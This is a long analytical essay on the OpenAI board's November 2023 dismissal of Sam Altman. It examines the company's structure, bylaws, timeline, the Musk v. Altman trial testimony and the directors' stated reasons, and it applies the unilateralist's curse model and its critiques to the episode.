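# The November 2023 firing of Sam Altman and the unilateralist's curse

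## OpenAI's board and the five days of November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023 the board of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been candid with it. Four of the six directors made the decision; the other two were Altman and the board's chairman, Greg Brockman. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff then threatened to leave. Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him were off the board. People who write about the risks of AI often cite the episode as a case of the unilateralist's curse. The curse arises when several well-meaning people can each take a step alone. Someone then takes it more often than is good, because only the most optimistic of them has to think it worthwhile. Whether the label fits depends largely on who could act in November 2023 and whose agreement they needed.

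### A charity in control of a company

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit. Its certificate of incorporation, which it filed with California's attorney general as part of its *Initial Registration Form* (2017), gives its purpose as funding research, development and distribution of AI technology for the public benefit. The certificate rules out private gain for anyone and gives the corporation no stock.

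That became a problem once the founders decided that they needed billions of dollars for computing power. To raise the money, they set up a second entity, OpenAI LP, which they announced in March 2019 (OpenAI, 2019). It was a "capped-profit" company in which investors and employees could hold stakes. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the nonprofit, whose board controlled the new company. Investors and employees signed papers that opened with a purple box warning that the company's obligation to the OpenAI Charter, its published statement of mission, came before their financial stakes. Only a minority of directors could hold stakes at a time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict.

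OpenAI LP had around 100 employees when it started and about 770 by November 2023. By then, investors reportedly valued the company at $80 billion (BBC, *How OpenAI created the perfect conditions for chaos*). Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion, according to Fortune (2023), but had no seat on the board of the charity, which still controlled the company.

OpenAI's directors owed their legal duty to its charitable mission, not to its investors. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Corporate Governance Lessons from the OpenAI Controversy* (2024) points out that this holds even when the mission is as vague as developing technology for the benefit of humankind. The Charter went further, declaring that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty" (a legal obligation to act in someone else's interest) "is to humanity". The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) thought such statements may have complicated the directors' position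 when they decided about Altman, since they were still bound by the ordinary duties of any nonprofit board. In principle, though, a director could vote for something that cost investors a great deal of money and still be doing the job as OpenAI had defined it.

### What the bylaws allowed

The bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, set different rules for removing a director and for dismissing a chief executive. The usual summary gives only the rule for directors, which let a majority of the directors remove any director by written consent, without notice or a meeting.

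OpenAI's bylaws allowed the corporation's "members" to remove a director at any time, with or without cause. The bylaws explicitly made the serving directors the only members, although the certificate of incorporation provides for no members at all. They could remove a director without a meeting or prior notice if enough of them signed a written consent to pass the motion at a meeting every member attended. On a board of six, that meant four signatures.

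The board had to act as a body to dismiss the chief executive. Dismissal also required no cause, though any employment contract still applied, but the procedure was stricter. Any two directors could call a special meeting, but every director had to get at least 48 hours' notice by telephone, in person or electronically. Acting without a meeting required every director's written consent. While Altman and Brockman were on the board, either route would have meant telling them.

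Together, the two sets of rules left a way around this. A director who lost their board seat also lost their membership. Four members could therefore remove Altman and Brockman from the board by signature, without warning. Those four would then be the whole board, so their signatures would be the unanimous consent needed to dismiss the chief executive. It is less clear whether the four took these steps in that order, because the company's announcement, OpenAI (2023), describes only "a deliberative review process" and does not set out the procedure.

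The 2016 text allows at most seven directors, but OpenAI's own list from March 2019 has eight names, and the board had nine members at the start of 2023. The directors had presumably amended that clause by then and may have amended others, which is another reason for caution about the exact wording.

### The directors

Three of the six directors in November 2023 were co-founders of OpenAI who also worked there. Altman was chief executive, Brockman was president and chairman of the board, and Ilya Sutskever was chief scientist.

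The other three were the independent directors. Adam D'Angelo ran Quora, the question-and-answer website. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur, had joined the board in November 2018, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Helen Toner was director of strategy at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research group. None of the three held equity in OpenAI. They needed one more vote for a majority, and Sutskever supplied it.

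At the beginning of 2023 the board had nine members, so removing a director would have taken five votes. Three directors left during the year and nobody replaced them: Reid Hoffman, the venture capitalist who co-founded LinkedIn; Shivon Zilis, also a venture capitalist; and Will Hurd, a former Republican congressman. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it had not seemed feasible before and he had been waiting until "the majority of the board is not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures produced such a majority, though he remembered them only as a rapid sequence with various causes.

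### 17 to 22 November

- Friday 17 November: Around noon in San Francisco, Altman learned on a video call that the board was dismissing him, and the public learned it within the hour. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive and removed Brockman as chairman; he had not known about the meeting, and he quit the company that day.
- Saturday 18 November: Investors pressed for Altman's return, and the board began to discuss it. Sutskever places on this day, or possibly the next, a short-lived proposal to merge OpenAI with Anthropic, a rival AI company.
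- Sunday 19 November: Altman and Brockman came to OpenAI's offices to negotiate, without success. The board replaced Murati, who was working to bring them back, with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch.
- Monday 20 November: Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever was among the signatories.
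- Tuesday 21 November: Late in the evening the two sides agreed that Altman would return under a new board. It would consist of Bret Taylor, a former Salesforce executive, as chairman, the economist Lawrence Summers, and D'Angelo.
- Wednesday 22 November: Much of the world woke to the news of the deal, which is why some accounts date the reinstatement to this day and others to the day before. Altman and Brockman did not get their board seats back, and Altman accepted an investigation into his conduct.

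Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their board seats under the agreement. D'Angelo, who had voted with them, kept his and still holds it. Altman has also had a seat since March 2024. OpenAI's *Our structure* explains that the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation in October 2025, and that the business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. The Foundation holds 26 percent of the business and can replace its directors at any time.

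### Where the evidence comes from

The first layer is the press coverage of November and December 2023. Reporters were writing within hours of events and relied largely on anonymous sources, while the board explained very little. Some of those sources were campaigning. The New Yorker reported in April 2026 that Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, had sent a journalist negative information about the board while he was helping Altman plan his return. The coverage is fairly reliable about who held which job on which day, but less reliable about motives.

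Two books followed in 2025, Keach Hagey's *The Optimist* and Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*. Both writers had more time and could go back to people after the panic was over. A lawyer later read Sutskever two sentences from a Wall Street Journal article that Hagey had drawn from her book. He had not spoken to her for the article. He confirmed the first sentence, which said he had been waiting for board dynamics that would let him replace Altman. The second said the staff's reaction astounded him because he had expected them to cheer. He disputed the cheering and said he had expected them not to feel strongly either way. Two sentences are a tiny sample, but they suggest that the book reports people's actions accurately and somewhat exaggerates their feelings.

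Sutskever gave those answers on 1 October 2025 in a pretrial deposition, where lawyers on both sides of the case questioned him under oath. It is the fullest sworn account from any of the four directors of how they reached the decision, but he was describing events two years old and often said he did not remember.

The deposition was part of *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit that went to trial in Oakland, California, at the end of April 2026. Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million in its early years, had sued in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of betraying the charity and enriching themselves from it. The firing came up at the trial because Musk maintained that he was reacting to the same deceptive conduct that the board had noticed in 2023, as AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports, and because much of the trial depended on whether Altman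 and Musk could be trusted. The jurors heard from Toner, McCauley, Sutskever, Murati, Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella.

On 18 May 2026 the nine jurors found unanimously for OpenAI after about two hours. They found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing under the statute of limitations (Fortune, 2026). The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted its finding the same day and dismissed the claims. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the deadline barred both main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and the jurors never considered whether Microsoft had aided the alleged breach. Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. He was right that the jury decided only the timing, since the verdict form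 described in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) shows answers only to those questions.

The verdict did not settle whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman or went about it properly. No claim in the case concerned either question, and the jury did not reach the merits of the claims that were brought. It is therefore a mistake to cite the result as a vindication of Altman or the testimony as a finding against him.

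The trial produced testimony under oath from people with a great deal at stake. Musk owns a competing AI company, xAI. Altman and Brockman were defendants, and Brockman disclosed in court that his share of OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Microsoft was also a defendant and held roughly 27 percent of the business after the 2025 restructuring. That stake is relevant to Nadella's denial, recorded in ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*, that he demanded Altman's reinstatement. Toner and McCauley had held no equity as directors, but they were defending the decision that led to the loss of their seats. Murati's interest is less clear. She ran the company for two days after the firing and, according to the newsletter article *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, championed the effort to bring Altman back. Yet Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) reports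 that she said in recorded testimony that he had at times deceived her and others.

Sutskever's interests are the best documented, because Musk's lawyer asked about them repeatedly. He left OpenAI in 2024 to start his own AI company, Safe Superintelligence, but still held a financial interest in OpenAI that had grown in value since he left. His lawyer told him not to say how much it was worth. He had received no bills for his legal representation and thought that OpenAI was probably paying, "because I don't know who else it would be". All this gave him reasons not to criticize OpenAI or Altman, so his word should count for more where he did, as when he confirmed that he had believed Altman showed a consistent pattern of lying. His criticism of the board is less clearly against his interests. He called the process rushed and the directors inexperienced in answer to OpenAI's own lawyer, and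 the answer suited OpenAI. But he was one of those directors, so he was also criticizing his own part in the decision.

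## What the unilateralist's curse is

The term was about ten years old when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas set out the argument in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), a working paper at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. The version people now cite is *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016).

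"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of rabbits in Australia. In the mid-nineteenth century the country had virtually no wild rabbits, although many people could have introduced them. In 1859 a wealthy grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England, reportedly thinking that a few could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Everyone else's restraint made no difference, because one person who underestimated the harm was enough. The more people who can take a step like that, the more likely it is that one of them will misjudge it badly enough to go ahead.

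### The formula

Suppose N agents are each considering an initiative whose true value to everyone is V*. If V* is negative, nobody should go ahead. No agent knows V*, so each relies on an estimate, which equals V* plus a random error d, and acts only if that estimate is above zero. The initiative happens if even one agent acts.

If an initiative's true value V* is negative, an agent wrongly acts when its estimate V* + d is positive, which happens when the error d is larger than −V*. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, a single agent correctly holds back with probability F(−V*) and wrongly acts with probability 1 − F(−V*).

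With N agents, nothing happens only if every one of them holds back. Their errors are independent, so the probabilities multiply, and the chance that all N hold back is F(−V*)^N. The chance that at least one of them acts is the remainder:

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

Bostrom and colleagues work this through for V* = −1, with errors that follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The initiative is then bad by one standard deviation, roughly the size of a typical mistake in judging it. F(1) is about 0.841, so a single agent wrongly acts 15.9 percent of the time. Four agents all hold back with probability 0.841 to the fourth power, or 0.501, which leaves a 49.9 percent chance that somebody acts. (The paper has four agents passing 50 percent, which is off by a hair. A fifth agent takes the figure to 57.8 percent.)

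The same formula gives the chance that at least one agent takes a bad step for other group sizes and other values:

| Agents | V* = −0.5 | V* = −1 | V* = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.9% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 52.2% | 29.2% | 4.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 49.9% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 57.8% | 10.9% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 82.2% | 20.6% |
| 20 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 36.9% |

Each of the twenty agents in the bottom row judges exactly as well as the lone agent in the top row. As the number of agents (N) grows, the probability that at least one of them acts approaches 100 percent for almost any distribution of errors. The exception is when errors have an upper limit and the initiative is so bad that even the largest possible error couldn't make it look good.

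Mildly bad initiatives are the most likely to go ahead, but they do the least damage. Multiplying each initiative's value by the probability that it goes ahead gives the expected loss, which for five agents is 0.42, 0.58 and 0.22 across the three columns. On these assumptions, the middling case has the highest expected loss because it is harmful enough to matter and still easy to mistake for a good idea.

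The group undertakes many bad initiatives but rarely misses a good one, because it does so only if every agent is too pessimistic at the same time. With five agents and V* = +1, that happens about once in 10,000 cases.

### Auctions and juries

Economists already knew a version of this problem, called the winner's curse. In an auction, each bidder estimates what the item is worth, and the one with the highest estimate wins. If the average estimate is about right, the highest one is too high and the winner overpays. The problem gets worse with more bidders, for the same reason that the unilateralist's curse gets worse with more potential rabbit importers. But bidders want a bargain, while the agents in the unilateralist's curse are all trying to do good.

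The Marquis de Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, is a more encouraging counterpart to the curse. If each member of a group is right more than half the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows. Bostrom and colleagues explain the contrast between the two in terms of estimates. As a group grows, its average estimate tends toward the truth, while its highest estimate rises further above it.

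When five agents face an initiative with V* = −1, the chance that it goes ahead depends heavily on how they decide. If any one of them can act alone, it goes ahead 57.8 percent of the time. If they decide by majority vote, it goes ahead 3.1 percent of the time, because at least three of them have to be wrong.

### What the result depends on

All the agents in the model aim at the common good and disagree only about whether the initiative serves it, so things can go wrong without anyone being greedy or foolish. Someone who takes a harmful step for private gain may do just as much damage, but the model does not cover that case.

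The four agents' errors are also independent and scatter evenly around the truth. The numbers change a lot if errors are correlated, as can happen when agents rely on the same evidence or assumptions. If all four agents relied only on the same misleading document, they would make the same mistake, and the chance of a bad step would be 15.9 percent, the same as for one agent. Correlated errors therefore weaken the curse, but they also make voting a less effective cure, because a majority that shares a mistake will vote for it. How much the OpenAI directors' evidence overlapped affects both the risk from the curse and how well voting protects against it.

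A general bias toward optimism would make even a lone agent act too often, and Bostrom and colleagues say that it has nothing to do with the curse. If agents are biased toward pessimism, the curse could sometimes be helpful, because having many agents would offset the excessive caution of each.

The curse also requires that each agent be able to act whatever the others think, though a group can meet this condition partially. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, a newsletter essay about campaigning on behalf of AI systems that might have minds, describes a group in which nobody can start a movement alone but any two members can. Two overoptimistic members are enough to start one, so the group avoids the unilateralist's curse but still has a milder form of the same problem. The danger shrinks as the required number rises. OpenAI's directors needed four signatures out of six,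 so they faced less of this danger than a group whose members could each act alone.

The last assumption, and probably the least realistic, is that the initiative has the same value whoever undertakes it. As *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out, people with poor judgment will take bad steps more often, and they will probably also carry them out worse. If so, the formula gives the right chance of a bad step for a given error rate but understates the harm.

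### Vetoes and reversals

In Norse myth, the goddess Hel promised to release the god Baldr from the underworld if everything in the world wept for him. Everything wept except one giantess, so Baldr stayed in the underworld. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse with the sign reversed. In this spoiler case, any one agent can block a step, so the agent with the most pessimistic estimate decides, and good steps happen too rarely. The table above also covers this case. If four agents can each veto an initiative with V* = +1, at least one of them wrongly vetoes it 49.9 percent of the time.

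The paper's real-world example is the United Nations Security Council, where each of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. Some vetoes surely reflect national interest, but governments often defend them as serving the common good. The United States did so in 2011 when it vetoed a resolution on Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would hinder peace talks. OpenAI's 2016 bylaws gave each director a similar veto over board action without a meeting, which required every director's signature. The curse is not an argument for giving everyone a veto, because that replaces a bias toward acting with an equally strong bias against it.

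The formula covers events only up to the moment somebody acts, which suits steps that others can't undo, such as releasing rabbits or publishing a weapon design. When others can undo a step, Bostrom and colleagues expect the problem to remain in a milder form, because undoing a mistake uses up resources and some of the harm may occur before anyone notices it. They add, in a single sentence, that there might even be a damaging tug-of-war between agents who disagree. They do not model this, and it is not obvious how to, since the damage would depend on how hard each side pulled as well as on whether the original step was a good idea. The possibility is relevant to Altman's firing, which was reversed after five days.

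### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose the principle of conformity. Anyone acting for the common good in such a situation should become less ready to act, or to block, alone, to the point where the group would no longer act too often or too rarely if everyone did the same. The name is a little misleading, because the principle doesn't require anyone to adopt the majority's opinion and still allows acting alone in some cases. Bostrom and colleagues describe three ways of following it.

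The simplest remedy is for the agents to talk. If five of them pool their information and act on the average of their estimates, an initiative with V* = −1 goes ahead only 1.3 percent of the time, which is better even than a vote. But the agents may not know of one another, and sometimes talking is itself dangerous, as when the question is whether to reveal a secret. They may also share everything they know and still disagree.

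Agents who cannot talk to each other can discount their own estimates of an initiative's value. Experienced auction bidders similarly bid less than they think an item is worth, because winning suggests they overestimated it. An agent's decision to act matters only if nobody else acts, in which case the others probably think the initiative is a bad idea. The agent can take this into account by judging the initiative as if the others had already decided against it.

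Bostrom and colleagues calculate how much agents should discount their estimates in a simple setting, where the initiative's value comes from a normal distribution around zero and the errors are as spread out as the values. A lone agent should act on any estimate above zero. With two agents, each should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and with four the threshold is 1. If four agents face an initiative with V* = −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that at least one of them acts from 49.9 to 8.8 percent. But they will also miss a good initiative with V* = +1 about 6 percent of the time, when with a threshold of zero they almost never would. These thresholds give the best available balance between acting on bad initiatives and missing good ones.

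Real people would struggle to do this, because they would have to know roughly how many others could act and how reliable everyone was, and express the stakes as a single number. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the method is often infeasible, so they offer a third approach, in which agents keep their opinions but defer to the group on whether to act. Almost any rule that gives the decision to one person or procedure will remove the bias. Even letting the tallest agent decide would make the group no worse than one person judging alone.

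They suggest better rules than that:

- Defer to existing institutions, such as laws and customs, where doing so would remove the bias. People already accept these, which is the attraction. But the institution may itself be biased, and national laws are no help when the agents are nations, because the most permissive country will decide.
- Hold a majority vote among those who could act, and abide by the result. One wild estimate then cannot determine the outcome.
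- If a vote is impossible, imagine one, and act only if you think that the majority would be in favor. This works less well when people overestimate how many others agree with them, but it still restrains those who know that they are unusually optimistic.

Sometimes people have to build the institution first. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to stop research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different sources) until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced broadly accepted guidelines.

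Voting raises the question of who should get a vote, which Bostrom and colleagues leave open. If three agents can take a step that affects millions, and two of them favor it while nearly all of the millions object, a vote among the three seems a poor test of the common good. Polling only those who can act may also skew the result, because people who thought the step was a bad idea may never have acquired the means to take it.

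### Whether people correct for it unprompted

The formula describes agents who act on their own estimates and ignore what they could infer from the others' inaction. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses a model from the theory of jury voting to work out what fully rational agents would do instead. Suppose fifteen scientists are deciding separately whether to publish a risky paper. Each has a private impression that is right 75 percent of the time, publication is as likely to be good as bad, and wrongly publishing the paper is as bad as wrongly withholding it.

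If the other fourteen follow their impressions and all stay silent, a scientist who favors publishing should conclude that the odds of being right are less than one in a million, and so stays silent too. But the others can reason in the same way, and if everyone is going to stay silent regardless, their silence is not evidence against publishing and the scientist may as well publish. The essay's solution to this loop is to randomize, with a scientist who has a favorable impression publishing about 15 percent of the time.

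By the essay's formulas, fifteen scientists who don't communicate publish a harmful paper 98.7 percent of the time if they are naive and about 43 percent of the time if they are rational. A majority vote would reduce that to 1.7 percent. The essay corrects loose talk about the curse more than it rebuts the paper, since treating the others' silence as evidence is one of the paper's own remedies.

*It Only Takes One* (Lewis, Allen and colleagues, 2024) reports eight experiments, with 1,518 participants, on whether people actually reason like this. Some gave hypothetical scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, lawyers and judges. In others, members of the public played games for money. In one game, a prize is in box A or box B, and each player gets a private hint of known reliability. The group opens A unless at least one player insists on B, in which case everyone gets B.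 Baldava has since turned this game into a computer simulation in *Unilateralist*.

Lewis and colleagues found that people usually acted too often. They tended to act when their own information made the step look slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But people also disliked the thought of being solely responsible for a bad result, and sometimes held back from a step that looked good to them. This fear of responsibility reduced the excess when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

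People seem to neglect the size of the group. In Baldava's approximation of the data, players wanted a hint to be about 76 percent reliable before insisting on B in a group of three, and about 77 percent in a group of forty. The best threshold rises from roughly 75 to 96 percent. If this is even approximately right, players in small groups come close to the best threshold, while those in large groups set theirs far too low.

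### The case for acting alone

In 1971 Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents that revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of the other people with access to them presumably thought that a leak would do more harm than good. If Ellsberg had decided by imagining a vote among them, he would have had to keep quiet. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case as an objection to their own argument and concede that much of what people now regard as progress came from dissenters whom their contemporaries opposed. The 2013 version of their paper included Galileo, who might have had to heed the Church under the principle, and called the implication embarrassing.

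They have several replies. People may remember the dissenters who turned out to be right and forget the rest. Ellsberg might also have won a vote that included the American public. But a principle that lets people choose the electorate can justify nearly anything. The 2013 version also mentions a practical problem in a footnote: outsiders cannot judge whether to release a secret without first learning it.

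A better reply is that two biases may have canceled each other out. If scholars in past centuries deferred far too much to authority, a bias toward acting alone would have brought them closer to the right level of deference, and removing it would have made things worse. On this view, the curse is real and the historical record is not evidence against it, but whether to correct for it depends on how conformist people still are. Bostrom and colleagues suspect that modern science, which rewards originality, is much less deferential than it was, but they offer this as a plausible guess, without evidence.

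Hornbein (2020) argues in *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* that the pressure to conform is as strong as ever. People still copy those around them and stay loyal to their group, and dissenters still lose funding and promotions or face lawsuits and prison. Finding better ways of doing things is already hard, and a general principle of conformity would make it harder. Hornbein thinks anyone who wants to stop a particular action should argue that it would cause a particular harm.

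That last piece of advice is sound, but the essay's examples are less convincing. Two of them are Oskar Schindler, who saved Jews from the Nazis, and Harriet Tubman, who led people out of slavery. The model doesn't apply to either case, because their opponents were not well-meaning colleagues who had estimated the common good differently. A commenter on the essay makes the same objection about Galileo and the Pentagon Papers. Ignaz Semmelweis, another of Hornbein's examples, is a harder case for defenders of the principle. He urged doctors to wash their hands, and the doctors who resisted presumably wanted their patients to live. Still, handwashing required little and was easy to stop, and acting alone does the least harm in such cases.

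The objection about shared goals also applies to the people who held back. Anyone who accuses a dissenter of falling for the curse needs to show that those people had the common good in mind and reached their views separately. Another commenter imagines a population in which 90 percent take their opinions from the same guru. The guru would have an overwhelming majority, but it would represent only one opinion. The commenter advises people to "think unilaterally, act multilaterally," because such a group's votes aren't worth much until it has people who think for themselves.

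Stuart Armstrong, also at Oxford, accepted the argument but questioned how often it matters. His *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (2016) mainly argues that institutions already deal with many such situations. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should normally pass it on, because later stages of testing exist to catch the dangers. Markets even depend on entrepreneurs who back ideas that most people consider worthless. Most of them will fail, but society is better off because they try.

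Armstrong argues that the curse should worry people where no such safeguards exist, as with rare but extreme disasters, areas with weak regulation, and new technologies. One of his examples is research that makes flu viruses more dangerous, because the usual scientific reviews developed around ordinary projects and weren't designed for a small chance of a catastrophe. He wrote in 2016 that future AI would belong to all three categories.

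## Why the directors removed Altman

The unilateralist's curse assumes good intentions, so it matters what the four directors hoped to achieve by removing Altman. They have mostly said that he was not honest with them and that he resisted their oversight. People often say the directors fired him over safety, but safety comes up in their accounts mainly as one of the subjects on which they thought he had misled them.

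Toner said in video testimony at the *Musk v. Altman* trial that there was "no one single cause". The directors spoke of a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty, candor and resistance to the board (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). McCauley testified that the board had "buckets of concerns". The Mendocino Voice lists these as resistance to oversight, lies, and worries raised by OpenAI's senior leaders. She also described what Atkins (2026), in *OpenAI CEO Altman Fueled 'Toxic Culture Of Lying,' Jury Told*, calls a "toxic culture of lying", though she knew of it at least partly from what others told the board.

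Altman rejected all of this in court. He would not concede that the board had fired him for lying, and instead attributed the episode to miscommunication and a breakdown in trust (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). "I was not trying to deceive the board," he said, adding that he felt bad about the misunderstandings (California Insider, *Altman testifies in OpenAI trial, fires back at accusations of cofounder Musk*). Musk's lawyer told him that Sutskever, Murati, Toner and McCauley had all testified that he lied to people or misled them. Altman replied that he was not aware of their testimony but did not agree with it.

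A pattern of dishonesty is hard to prove or disprove. Toner said in a 2024 podcast interview that Altman could always explain away any single case, and that after years of this all four directors had stopped believing him. Dealing with a habitual liar may well be like this, but it would look much the same if a busy chief executive kept leaving things out and directors who had lost patience with him kept taking the omissions for lies. The individual examples therefore matter, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

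### What Altman told the board

The facts are clearest for the OpenAI Startup Fund, which invests in young AI companies. Altman personally owned the fund, which was worth $175 million according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting. In the podcast interview, transcribed in *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT*, Toner complained that he never told the board he owned the fund, while constantly presenting himself as a director with no financial interest in the company. OpenAI answered that it had put the fund in Altman's name to get started quickly, had always meant the arrangement to be temporary, and had given him no financial interest in the fund. By April 2024 he no longer owned it.

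Toner's claim about his constant denials is harder to confirm. The essay *An evaluation of Helen Toner’s interview on the TED AI Show* cites as the nearest public example Altman's remark to a Senate committee that he had no equity in OpenAI. He held none directly, but Musk's lawyer objected at the trial that Altman had not mentioned an indirect interest held through another company. Altman said of his outside investments in general that he had disclosed his conflicts and stayed out of transactions where appropriate.

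Even if Altman made no money from the fund, the directors had good reason to want to know about it. OpenAI restricted directors who held stakes in the company, and a board can apply such rules only to interests it knows about.

A more serious example concerns GPT-4, which OpenAI was preparing in the winter of 2022. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that a joint OpenAI-Microsoft safety committee had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to the model. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. This is a much better example than the fund because Altman allegedly made a specific factual claim about safety that someone could check against the committee's decisions.

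Toner said in 2024 that Altman repeatedly gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's few formal safety processes, but she gave no details, an omission that *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* fairly criticizes. Hagey's account supplies a detail, though it comes from insiders and the committee's records are not public. Altman has said in general that there were misunderstandings and that he never meant to deceive anyone, which could apply here too. He might have misremembered what the committee had approved, or passed on what someone else had told him.

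### The dispute over Toner's article

In October 2023 Toner and two co-authors published *Decoding Intentions*, a paper about how governments and companies can make their promises on AI believable. The paper compared OpenAI unfavorably with Anthropic, which had delayed releasing its chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. Altman told Toner that she had harmed OpenAI by criticizing it publicly. He then approached other directors, one at a time, about removing her from the board.

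Altman was accused of misleading other directors. The New York Times reported that he told them McCauley wanted Toner removed, and that McCauley called this "absolutely false" when they asked her. The Wall Street Journal reported more cautiously that he had left a misleading perception. *An evaluation of Helen Toner's interview on the TED AI Show* concluded in 2024 that the evidence was equivocal. At that time, Toner was the only person who had made the accusation under her own name.

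The evidence has improved since then because McCauley testified at the trial that Altman had misrepresented her position to another director, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope* (2026). She knows what her position was, but she did not hear the conversation in which Altman allegedly misrepresented it. The charge therefore still depends on the other director's account, and on whether Altman lied or had misread her. Responding to Toner's interview, Altman said he "very significantly" disagreed with her recollection of events.

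Sutskever testified that he found Toner's article strange and that it was "not far from obviously inappropriate" for an OpenAI director to publish it. He had discussed with Altman whether Toner should leave the board and had supported the idea at least once. So Altman was not alone in wanting her removed, and it was hardly outrageous for a chief executive to object when one of his directors praised a competitor in print.

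Removing a director required four signatures. Altman and Brockman would have supplied two for Toner's removal, and Sutskever a third if he kept to his view, so McCauley or D'Angelo would have had to provide the fourth. If Altman falsely reported that McCauley was in favor, as alleged, he could have made the removal look almost certain to anyone who was undecided.

The dispute also gave Toner a personal reason to want Altman gone, which complicates any claim that the directors acted purely for the common good. Toner says they were already talking seriously about firing him when it happened in late October. Her word alone is weak evidence, since she would be unlikely to say otherwise. But Sutskever had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, and the people who wanted Toner out were not threatening his seat, so at least one of the four directors had reasons unrelated to the dispute.

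### Resistance to oversight

The directors say, more or less, that Altman kept them uninformed about ChatGPT without lying to them. Toner testified that she learned of its November 2022 release from screenshots on Twitter. Robertson and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, report that this did not surprise her, because she was used to the board not being very informed. She concluded that Altman did not want to help the directors oversee him.

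According to Khaleej Times, Zilis, who was also a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about OpenAI releasing ChatGPT without any communication with the directors. She was a firsthand witness but not a neutral one, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children.

Altman responded to Toner in a 2024 interview, saying that OpenAI had thought of ChatGPT as a low-key research release, that the model behind it had been available for about eight months, and that he had talked a lot with the board about release plans. The first point has good support. The Atlantic reported that employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week, and that the highest guess was 100,000.

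That is a decent defense against the charge that he hid something momentous. It is a weaker defense against the charge that he didn't keep the board informed, since discussing a general plan for releases is different from telling the directors about a launch, and Altman does not seem to say that he told them. How bad the omission was depends on what the board normally heard about. *Helen Toner ex OpenAI board member we learned about ChatGPT* makes this point with an exaggerated example. Not mentioning ChatGPT would be striking if the directors had been discussing whether to buy a coffee machine, but less so if they met once a year to go over the finances. No public evidence shows that Altman broke an explicit rule about what to report.

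The directors took such omissions seriously because, as McCauley explained, OpenAI's structure could work only if the company's leaders kept the board informed. When she joined the board in 2018, she was "cautiously optimistic" about that structure, which she understood as a way to resist pressure from investors. She testified that Altman was not forthcoming enough for it to work. The directors had a point about needing to be informed, because nobody else had both the power to step in and a legal duty to the mission.

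Altman has not accepted that he resisted oversight, but he testified that he would return only if the old board left and its replacement was "stable" and "would work with me". Someone inclined to believe the directors will take that last phrase as support for their complaint, but it is also a fairly natural condition for a chief executive to set after a board has fired him without warning.

### The Sutskever memo

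Sutskever's memo was 52 pages long. On the first page he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", of undermining his executives and of setting them against one another. He thought the board should dismiss Altman. Press reports of Sutskever's trial testimony differ on how long he spent collecting the evidence. Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) gives about a year, while a CNN report carried by ABC7 News gives months. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati.

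OpenAI's lawyer took him through several parts of the memo at his deposition. Sutskever had alleged, among other things, that:

- Altman told him and Jakub Pachocki, a senior researcher, conflicting things about how OpenAI would be run.
- Altman would neither accept nor reject the demands of Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of Anthropic, who wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.
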